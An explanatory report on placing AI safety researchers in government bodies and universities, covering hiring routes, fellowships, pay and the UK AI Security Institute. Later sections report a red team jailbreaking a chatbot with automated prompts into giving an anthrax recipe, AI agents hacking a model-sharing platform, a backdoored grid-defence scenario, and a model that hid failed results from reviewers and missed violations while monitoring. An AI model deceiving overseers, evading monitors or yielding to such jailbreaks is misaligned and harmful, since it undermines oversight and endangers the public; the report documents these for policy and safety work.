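# Placing AI safety researchers inside governments, regulators and universities: what it gains and what it costs

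## What is embedding, and which gaps is it meant to close?

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Much of the work is technical. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Control researchers look for ways to stop a system from doing damage if alignment fails. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. AI governance researchers work on law, standards and international agreements.

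Most of these people work for AI companies, nonprofits or a few university groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research test models or do their own research, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is one of the better-known academic groups. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and only tens on each of many other AI risks. The academic share may also be shrinking. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the companies are pulling professors and students out of universities, along with the expertise society needs to govern AI.

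That leaves few safety researchers in the places where officials decide what to do about the technology. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, researchers long held their debates in private, with company executives and the policymakers they could reach. The article also cites a survey that asked 17 prominent safety experts about their community's mistakes. Their biggest complaints were over-theoretical argument and insularity. A policymaker who meets a safety researcher for an hour then returns to colleagues who have never heard the researcher's case.

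### What counts as embedding

Embedding means placing someone with AI safety training and concerns, for months or years, on the staff of an institution with a different main purpose or culture. This host institution may be an agency, regulator, ministry or university department. For example, a researcher who has spent four years on alignment might join a competition authority for two. She reads the same case files and answers to the same managers as her colleagues who review mergers. When two AI developers propose to merge, she can explain, before the authority has settled its view, how a lead in automated research might affect the market.

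A lobbyist might want the same decision from that authority. But the lobbyist works for the party that wants it, and the officials discount the advice accordingly. Grants are different again. A funder who gives an economics department money for work on AI changes what the existing staff have time for, without adding anyone who knows the safety literature. (If the money pays for a new post and a safety researcher fills it, that is embedding, whoever signs the cheque, although the funder's identity then matters a good deal.)

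Safety jobs at AI companies are the closest to embedding in daily experience, since a safety researcher there also works among people with other priorities. But an AI company builds and sells AI systems, while a host institution answers to the public or to an academic discipline, and some hosts have legal power over the companies. Much of the safety field already works at these companies, so one more hire there does little for the problems the field neglects.

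### Four futures and the people already working on them

Those unattended problems are the reason for the strategy. A coverage gap is a plausible AI future, or part of one, that neither the AI safety field nor any established profession is preparing for. Four futures come up most often in this discussion, and each falls at least partly within an existing profession's area of work.

The safety field itself works on **sudden takeover**, in which a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers did not intend) gains power so fast that people can no longer correct or stop it. This is known as loss of control. Most of the roughly 1,000 people in alignment and control have something like this in mind. They know the systems well but tend to know much less about how a ministry would act on a warning, who would have the authority to order a shutdown, or how long the order would take.

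**Gradual loss of human influence** could happen even if researchers succeed in preventing AI systems from scheming or seeking power, according to Fenwick (2025). *Gradual disempowerment* describes how people may have good reasons to hand AI systems more and more control over the economy, politics and culture, until human interests count for little. Fenwick adds that people disagree about how serious the problem is. It is closest to the work of political scientists, constitutional lawyers and scholars of public administration, who study how governments stay answerable to citizens. But they are used to looking for a breach, such as a stolen election or an official who exceeds his powers, and here each step may be lawful and sensible. For example, a benefits office automates its decisions because the software is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, then a tax office does the same, then a court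 registry. Alignment researchers can miss the problem too, since every one of those systems may be doing what its owner asked.

One mechanism connects this with the third future, **concentration of power through AI**. Democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration* points out that automation could remove that reason if AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue. The profile also describes faster routes to concentrated power. Leaders of large projects have always had to persuade many people that the work was at least acceptable (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), but a small group with a large AI workforce would not need to.

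Many professionals work on concentrated power in general, including competition lawyers, anti-corruption investigators, election monitors and historians of dictatorship. 80,000 Hours counts only a few dozen people working on the kind that AI would drive, and fewer who do so full time. The count covers only people the organisation happens to know of, but the group would still be tiny if the true number were five times higher. The established professions tend to miss how much their safeguards depend on people refusing to cooperate, such as soldiers who will not fire or clerks who will not sign. Even the specialists have divided the subject into pieces. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, describes the work on AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse" (the idea that states neglect their citizens once AI brings in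 the money) as the best so far, but says that all of it covers only a subset of the possible scenarios.

The profile advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not to work on it directly, because thinking on the problem is still at an early stage and a bad plan could backfire. A researcher embedded in a competition authority would be in roughly that position, keeping the risk in mind while doing other work.

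**Economic or military disruption** is a subject for two large professions. Economists study how machines affect wages and jobs, and some have begun to do so for advanced AI. Their evidence comes from earlier technologies, which replaced one kind of labour at a time, as the spinning jenny did. AI could replace many kinds at once, and in one of the extreme scenarios 80,000 Hours describes, wages fall to very low levels and stay there. An economist who extrapolates from past automation, in which displaced workers found other work, may give that scenario too little weight.

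Defence planners know a great deal about chains of command and about testing equipment before they buy it. Safety researchers would alert them to another danger, an AI system that behaves well in every test but is loyal to someone else. 80,000 Hours describes three ways a person could use military AI to seize a country: developers might train the systems to obey an individual official instead of the law, someone might build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker might hack many systems at once. It concedes that coups in mature democracies are almost unknown, but worries that competition between great powers could rush the systems into service before anyone has learned to detect a hidden loyalty.

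### A different account of what is neglected

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts the problem by how people respond to AI rather than by futures. It places responses on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society. The horizontal axis is how seriously someone takes the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the slowness of organisations.

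Many AI chief executives take the technology seriously but expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share it, which is why they concentrate on slowing the technology down. People with the opposite view treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. Few people take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, determinists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, sceptics reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers, and the conversation usually stops there. Kapoor and colleagues want to start from the sceptics' reply and ask how regulators could make drug testing faster.

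The position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. In the 2026 statement, they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, that institutions need serious reform, and that alignment is only one defence among many. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, "the most neglected component today". They make this claim as part of a worldview, in a post launching their own research organisation to work on resilience, so it deserves about as much trust as a careers nonprofit's list of neglected careers.

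Many safety researchers would land in the chart's determinist corner and many host institutions in its status-quo corner, which is awkward for embedding. A researcher who arrives with warnings about superintelligence may give a cautious agency one more reason to block useful technology when, on this view, the agency needs help changing how it works. The disagreement about pace also affects whether a posting is long enough to be useful. If organisations hold AI's effects back for a decade or more, a two-year posting has time to produce results, but if AI systems soon automate AI research, its results may come too late. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans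 to repeat the tests as models improve, and a different result would weaken the case for slow institutional work.

### The argument in numbers

Intelligent researchers can leave a likely future uncovered, usually because of how they choose their work. Suppose they multiply the probability of a future by the leverage of effort in it, meaning the share of the harm that a given amount of work would prevent if that future came about. The figures here are illustrative.

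| Future and way of working | Probability | Leverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from within the safety field | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| B, from within the safety field | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B, from inside a host institution | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Future A might be a sudden takeover, where researchers have technical problems they know how to attack. Future B is three times as likely, but a safety researcher at a nonprofit can do little about it. If every researcher ranks the futures by score, meaning likelihood times leverage, they all pick A and nobody works on B. But an existing institution may already handle part of B, with legal powers, records, a budget and the trust of other agencies, none of which a nonprofit could build quickly. If joining it doubles the researcher's leverage, from 0.1 to 0.2, the score for B rises to 0.12 and overtakes A.

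The margin is small and rests on guesses, because nobody has measured leverage in this sense. For B to match A, moving into the institution must raise leverage by two-thirds, to about 0.17. A sceptic who thinks that becoming a junior official raises it by only a third will still prefer A.

The value of embedding also depends on the host's attitude. A researcher whose managers ignore her, or assign her briefings on chatbots in schools, has joined the institution without gaining its leverage. If an unwilling host makes her work on B worthless, the chance of a willing one must exceed five in six for the expected score to pass 0.10. If she can still do as much under an unwilling host as she would have done outside, two in three is enough. Either way, a researcher weighing an offer should spend more time finding out what the prospective manager wants than refining the probability of B.

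The leverage of 0.5 is also an average. An unusually gifted alignment researcher might have a leverage of 0.7 on A, for a score of 0.14, and she should stay where she is. The argument applies best to people who have only a small advantage in technical work, or who have other training that a host would value, such as in law or economics.

The comparison also assumes that A and B are equally bad. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale as well as neglectedness and solvability, and it gives permanent catastrophes enormous weight because, once future generations count, a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people. If A is twice as bad as B, its score doubles to 0.20 and embedding loses. This objection is strong when B is a severe recession, but much weaker when B is a gradual loss of human influence, which Fenwick notes could itself be an existential catastrophe.

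The other assumption is that leverage stays constant as more people arrive, when it probably falls. If the next researcher to take up A had a leverage of only 0.3, both futures would score 0.06 and researchers would begin to spread out without help from any host. Embedding would then speed up a correction that would have happened anyway. It is unclear how quickly researchers notice that their own speciality has become crowded, and people who have spent years on one problem are often slow to admit it.

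### AI safety institutes, and three costs

Governments have created AI safety institutes with safety researchers in mind. These government bodies test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the earliest ones, in the UK, the US and Japan. All three were technical bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced systems. Their main activity was safety evaluation, in which staff gave a model a range of tasks to learn what it could do in areas such as cyberattack or chemical and biological misuse. They also did research, helped write standards, and brought governments, companies and scientists together. In 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Office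 does some of the same work but belongs to a different class because it also regulates.

Placing a researcher in such an institute still counts as embedding. The institute shares the researcher's purpose but not their culture, because it is part of a government, answers to ministers and follows civil-service rules. A change of government can also change its purpose.

The narrow mandate can also leave gaps in coverage. Araujo and colleagues explain that AI affects many sectors, and that each sector's own agency will handle those effects better, while the most advanced models change so fast that they merit a separate body. This division of labour works if the labour ministry, the competition authority and the defence department each employ someone who is thinking about advanced AI. Otherwise, a country can have an excellent safety institute and still leave three of the four futures mostly unaddressed.

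Critics of embedding see three drawbacks to gaining access by joining a host. One is *capture*, in which a public body's decisions come to serve the interests of a company, funder or faction rather than the public's. Safety institutes are exposed to capture because they lack legal powers and so need companies' cooperation to examine models before release. In 2024, some analysts quoted by Araujo and colleagues feared that close and productive relations with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

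*Dilution* occurs when people reword a safety goal and trade it off to fit the host institution, weakening or replacing it in the process. Outsiders face a similar problem. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he worried that a popular movement trying to address everyone's concerns about AI would end up dropping existential risk, the concern that should be central. Inside an agency, the pressure comes from colleagues and ministers rather than the public, and it may be harder to notice because there is a good local reason for each new wording.

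*Loss of independence* means losing the freedom to choose research questions, publish findings and disagree in public without permission from the host or a company. How much freedom researchers lose depends heavily on the host. A university department normally lets its staff keep most of it, but a civil servant who publicly contradicts a minister will probably lose their job before long.

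## How do safety researchers get into public institutions?

How much independence researchers keep depends partly on the contract they join under. A permanent civil servant, an academic on loan and a fellow paid by a charity may do the same work in the same office, but different people select them, pay them and can remove them.

### Government hiring, ordinary and fast-track

In ordinary hiring, a public body advertises a post, assesses applicants against published criteria and pays the person it hires from its own budget, often for a whole career. *Deputy Director Research Unit Artificial Intelligence*, an advert from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is typical. The director of the AI Security Institute (AISI) chairs a panel that checks each applicant's evidence against a written specification, and failing to address one criterion can hurt an application.

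The hiring procedure guards against favouritism, but it gives an advantage to people who know how to write applications for it. A self-taught alignment researcher with a bachelor's degree and three good papers may be rejected in the first round of screening. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, notes that US hiring filters expect advanced degrees or long CVs, and that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge such a candidate themselves.

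US agencies can sometimes hire people without a competitive process. LawAI identifies three routes that suit short appointments. One is Schedule A, a set of job categories that the government's personnel office has exempted from competitive hiring.

| | Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Anyone | Usually anyone, but some categories are narrower |
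| Who pays | The agency, the home employer or both | The agency, unless the person waives pay | The agency |
| How long | Two years, plus one extension of up to two more | Renewable indefinitely for as-needed work | Varies; some categories cap the days worked per year |
| Main limit | Cannot supervise federal employees | Cannot do the work of regular staff | No sharing of salary costs |

On all three routes, the agency chooses the person, and federal rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs generally apply. Because of the limit on consultants, an agency that employs two model evaluators and needs four cannot hire the other two as consultants. LawAI puts the usual wait for these routes at three to six months.

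### Loans from a home employer

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow someone who remains on another organisation's staff. Suppose an agency wants an evaluator from METR. The agency first certifies METR as an eligible nonprofit, which it can do only once it has a particular person in mind. The certificate is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it. The two organisations then negotiate the work, the hours and how to split the cost. Official guidance is to divide the cost according to who benefits, but they can agree on any split, including one in which METR keeps paying the whole salary. A foundation can also cover the cost by giving the money to METR. Few agencies have the legal power to accept such a gift directly.

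The evaluator must have worked at METR for at least 90 days before the loan. At the agency she can lead a project and assign tasks, but she cannot write a federal employee's annual appraisal. After four continuous years she must return to METR for at least 12 months. She must follow federal ethics rules throughout the loan, including the limits on political activity, and afterwards she may not advise METR in connection with the work she did for the agency. Either organisation can end the loan at any time, and it ends automatically if she leaves METR.

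The Act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations. A researcher at Anthropic would therefore have to resign, join a nonprofit and work there for 90 days before an agency could borrow her. Universities qualify, but one expert told LawAI that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for these assignments even when they give plenty of notice.

The European Commission has a similar arrangement for seconded national experts. Most come from the governments of member states, which keep paying their salaries while the Commission adds a daily allowance. A secondment lasts up to two years at first and normally no more than four in total. Someone without a government employer can instead apply to become a temporary or contract agent, paid by the Commission, usually for six years at most. Temporary agents must tell the Commission about any new job they plan to take within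 two years of leaving.

### The UK's exemption for specialists

British law requires fair and open competition for civil-service jobs, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, to make exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI asked for help in 2024. The people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

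The Commission responded with "class approvals", in which it approves in advance a type of role and a hiring procedure that includes several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI then chooses people without asking permission for each one. In return, AISI reports on its appointments, and the Commission publishes the senior ones. The Commission started with a small allowance, raised it as AISI's reporting improved, and has since offered the scheme to other organisations. It praises the result, which is unsurprising because it helped to design the scheme, and it does not report how long AISI now takes to hire someone.

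The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments from April to October 2025, each for 24 months. They included a head of alignment, a head of testing and several engineers. Pay Band 2 is the director level of the senior civil service, so AISI could pay a research engineer as much as an official who runs a large division.

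The AI Security Institute also invites applicants of any nationality in its job adverts, which widens the field. When senior staff leave, the Business Appointment Rules restrict the jobs they can take next. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review that recommends modernising those rules.

### The Horizon Fellowship, step by step

A public body may want a researcher but have neither the money nor a vacancy. Private fellowships let it take one on anyway. A prominent American example is the Horizon Fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit. The fellowship pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work for one or two years in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank.

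The Horizon Institute for Public Service makes the first selection. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and complete short paid work tests, according to its 2025 notice. They need no policy experience. Horizon's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists three levels for the 2027 intake: junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of work experience; fellows, who have at least three years or a PhD; and a new senior level for people with 12 years or more. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

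Once selected, Horizon fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explains in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows learn who holds influence in Washington and how to write for policymakers. Fellows then approach the offices that interest them, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and each office decides whom to take. Once the placement begins, the host office directs all the fellow's work and Horizon pays the salary. Fellows on loan to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act must also follow federal ethics rules.

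These routes are all slow. The Horizon Institute closed applications for its 2027 intake on 30 August 2026, and most placements will start about ten months later, in summer 2027. An agency with a vacancy could have hired someone directly in half that time.

Opportunity Desk (2026), a listings site, gives the salaries for that intake as $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 the two lower levels paid $70,000 and $105,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle then that he deliberately kept pay modest, because a higher salary would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The senior rate doesn't fit that policy well, because it is well above the 2025 ceiling of about $163,000 for a federal expert or consultant. A senior fellow who stayed on by that route would take a pay cut.

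All the figures on results come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service itself. In an early-2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate*, Horizon reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in its 2026 intake, the largest so far. In its 2025 notice, it reports that 100% of its alumni went on to full-time policy or public-service jobs, or to graduate programmes.

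That 100% includes people who went to think tanks and graduate schools as well as government, so the share who stayed in public service could be much lower. It also reflects only where people went next, and some may have left since. Horizon selects people who already want such careers, so some would have found a way in without it.

Not every fellow is a safety researcher. Some early fellows audited AI tools for equity or studied Russian biotechnology, and one helped run the government's free COVID test programme. Zwetsloot says Horizon takes no policy positions and turns away donors who want to buy particular outcomes, but critics have objected to its early reliance on Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about long-term AI risks.

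The Horizon Institute for Public Service also runs a part-time, remote Career Accelerator. According to its job advert, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, the second group had 45 participants, and Horizon had approved 15 career grants of up to $100,000 each.

### Pay and security clearance

LawAI reports that the most sought-after company researchers earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. Someone who left a $1 million salary for an expert's post at $163,000 would lose 84% of their income. British government salaries are no closer to company pay. DSIT offered at most £174,000 for the official in charge of AI across the whole department (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*), and the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote AI within the civil service (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for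 AI innovation director*).

These pay comparisons exaggerate the problem for many candidates, since academics and nonprofit staff earn far less than the industry's highest-paid researchers. For company staff, shares may be the bigger obstacle. A researcher who holds stock in an AI developer has a conflict of interest in almost any government job on AI, and few people will take a six-month posting if it means selling a stake that could multiply in value.

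Researchers may also have to wait for a security clearance. In the US, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. A researcher on a one-year fellowship could spend most of it excluded from her colleagues' discussions of the subject she came to work on. Past drug use can disqualify people or put them off applying, which LawAI considers a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

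In most cases, only citizens can get a US security clearance. Most people in the US with a PhD in AI were born abroad, and many of them have not become citizens. Horizon welcomes green card holders as well as citizens in its recruitment post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, but a green card holder would be of limited use to an office that handles classified material.

### Finding experts in a crisis

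In one scenario from LawAI's report on emergencies, an AI system that defends the American power grid stops flagging a certain kind of intrusion just as a hostile country invades a US ally. Operators suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on. Leaving the system running may help the attackers, but shutting it down would remove the operators' main defence against other attacks. They need people who can analyse the model's inner workings within days.

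Few such people work for the government. When LawAI was writing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, had slightly more than 20 staff. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but a number had since left. The leading AI companies employed hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. Outside the companies, LawAI considers federally funded research centres such as RAND the easiest to call on, because many of their staff already have clearances. LawAI's account of where these people work is a best guess based on interviews and public information. Even officials have no shared list of AI specialists with clearances.

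The most ambitious of LawAI's six proposals is a national reserve corps. Its members would keep their normal jobs, get clearances in advance, train together and report for duty when called, with job protections like those of military reservists. They would serve as "special government employees", a status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules for people who work only part of the year. A cheaper alternative is to sign loan agreements now and activate them in an emergency. But the lender can cancel at any time, and a research group is most likely to want its experts back during a crisis. Another proposal would open the loan scheme to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

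Within a year of the report, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated their behaviour. The episode fits LawAI's account of where the skills are. A reserve corps would still not substitute for embedding, because someone who arrives for two weeks can examine a model but has had no time to earn the trust of the officials who must act on her findings.

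### Would company researchers come?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left with similar warnings, but this time key colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed his view. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in Transformer as an open letter to company researchers. He grants that staff inside have far more information and resources than anyone outside, but argues that their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

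Bengio's alternative is LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and similar groups. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, but a job there is not a government job. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from political as well as commercial pressure. Bengio also doubts that governments will regulate in time, so readers he persuades have some reason to prefer a nonprofit to a ministry. Joe Benton had already chosen a nonprofit, and he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was moving to METR.

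If many more people left AI companies, public bodies could hire only some of them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Signing does not mean they plan to resign. But if a tenth of them left and looked for public posts, there would be about 117 candidates, more than five times CAISI's staff in late 2025 and more than three times Horizon's largest intake. Many would also be hard for the US government to hire because they lack citizenship or hold shares they do not want to sell. Britain could hire them more easily because AISI can take foreigners and skip open competition, although its exemptions cover a limited number of posts.

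The federal government's best chance of using these researchers may be to borrow them from METR. A researcher who had followed Benton there could be loaned to a federal agency after 90 days. If METR could spare her and agreed to keep paying her, the agency would need neither a vacancy nor a salary budget.

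## What has the UK gained by hiring safety researchers?

Britain set up a new public body and hired its experts directly. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government created a taskforce on advanced AI, gave it £100 million and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. That November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called AISI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that ministers could regulate advanced AI well only if they understood it better, so the institute would gather evidence on the most capable systems. Its remit included safety and security.

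Several early recruits came from AI companies. Jade Leung had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind. David Krueger, an alignment researcher then at Cambridge, helped the taskforce plan its first research. By May 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the technical team had more than 30 members, Leung was chief technology officer, and the institute was about to open an office in San Francisco, close to OpenAI and Anthropic.

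AISI continued to hire, appointing 15 people without open competition between April and October 2025. That is about half the size of its 2024 technical team, though some of them will have replaced people who left. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million of new money, on top of £200 million from the last spending review, but AISI gets only part of this, because the money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

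### Geoffrey Irving's two years

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving gave two main reasons for leaving DeepMind. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to hear about the risks while they could still act. And very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he expected to achieve more at AISI than in a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured AISI. He was also somewhat uneasy about his old job, since safety work at an AI company can speed up AI as well as make it safer.

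Irving officially started in April 2024. Within days, colleagues asked him to help word the Seoul commitments, which 16 AI companies signed at a summit the following month. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. Small technical choices can change what such a promise means. For example, a model might exceed a threshold with its safeguards off but stay well under it with them on.

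In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving says his task was to make sure the technical details were right. He does not say which words he changed, and another specialist might have caught the same mistakes. The commitments were voluntary, so companies could break them however well they were drafted. Still, an outside expert could have helped only if an official had thought to call one before the text was final.

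Irving's job broadened after that. He estimates that at first about 80% of his technical advice was narrow, mostly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The other 20% ranged from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the end the proportions had reversed, and he gave 20% to alignment and 80% to advising most of AISI's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

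Someone who thinks good advice to government is scarce will see this as success. An alignment researcher might object that the field lost most of a senior colleague's week, and Irving gives that critic little evidence to judge by. He names the Seoul wording and AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as visible cases where technical work fed into policy. He also says much more happens out of public view, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

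Irving says AISI's work varies with the risk. Companies broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have built safeguards, so AISI can attack those safeguards and report which attacks succeed. Experts disagree much more about loss of control. When AISI began research on controlling untrustworthy models, no company had defences for it to test, so one team of its researchers simulated the defences and another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind, which Irving welcomes but does not claim credit for.

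He has also changed his mind about independent research. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work does need a company's resources, such as experiments with full-scale training or with complete access to the inner workings of the strongest models. But he thinks the companies' safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly out of groupthink, and that other strategies might be the ones that work.

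Irving writes that AISI's work is sometimes good because it happens inside the government, and sometimes because AISI is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A well-funded charity could do the second kind of work, which complicates the argument for embedding researchers in government. Irving is moving back to California for family reasons. He will start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue to advise AISI from there.

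He is enthusiastic about the first kind. He reports close access to senior decision-makers and says friction with the rest of government has fallen, because officials gave AISI more freedom once its unusual methods produced results. He has a reason to present the work favourably, since he is also advertising his own job and asks experienced research directors to get in touch.

### What the tests found

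AISI's evaluations are easier to judge than its private advice. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team, a group led by Xander Davies that attacks models as a malicious user would, asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe.

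The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system its staff have tested, but it also records progress. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as another's, though the two models were released only six months apart. AISI's testers may deserve some credit for such improvements. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had let AISI and its US counterpart probe their safeguards, and Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* quotes AISI's aim of helping developers strengthen their systems as well as informing governments.

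AI's hacking ability has also risen quickly. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length was doubling every eight months, then every five months or less by February 2026. Models released since then have improved faster still, according to the same article. The length nearly triples in a year at the eight-month rate and grows more than fivefold at the five-month rate. A minister who approves a two-year defence plan based on the slower rate will be badly unprepared if the faster one is right.

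The findings on oversight are the most relevant to loss of control. Companies often monitor one AI system by having another read its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by staff at the AI Security Institute, draws on pre-release tests and reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. It also acknowledges an incident in the institute's own testing in which a system did not behave as intended.

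Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports findings from AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and letting it see the written reasoning as well raised this to 51%. In 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour hard to interpret.

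These findings have reached ministers by several routes. Irving describes meetings where machine-learning researchers worked out policy with lawyers and civil servants. Until September 2026 Leung was both AISI's technology chief and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and so could take AISI's results directly to Downing Street. In November AISI's leaders wrote to the Prime Minister.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

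In the passages Faisal quotes from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that those techniques have "significant limitations".

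The directors based their argument on how much AI already contributes to the companies' research. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The directors argued that if the trend continues, AI systems will do more of the development, and do it faster, while people become less able to monitor them. They concluded that capabilities could advance faster than oversight, potentially causing significant harm, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

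The next day Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister on policy. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who raised the subject, posted a transcript titled *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, Burnham reads out two passages of the letter, one on companies using AI to build AI and one with the directors' conclusion. He kept the words "highly uncertain" both times.

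The passage Burnham had just read described it as highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. He then went a little further, adding that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes that phrase to the letter, but in the transcript it is Burnham's own comment. He also called the situation a dangerous tipping point.

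Neither passage covered the limits of safety methods, although Burnham had the whole letter published that afternoon. The omission is awkward because his first principle for an international agreement was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. His experts had just told him that nobody knows how to guarantee that AI will do what people want. If they are right, no frontier developer can currently meet the standard, and one obvious inference is that companies should slow down until they can. In the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's evaluators, but proposed no limit on the pace of development.

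The warning came on Sunday and the policy changed on Monday, but the events of the previous two months make that timing weaker evidence of influence than it first appears.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
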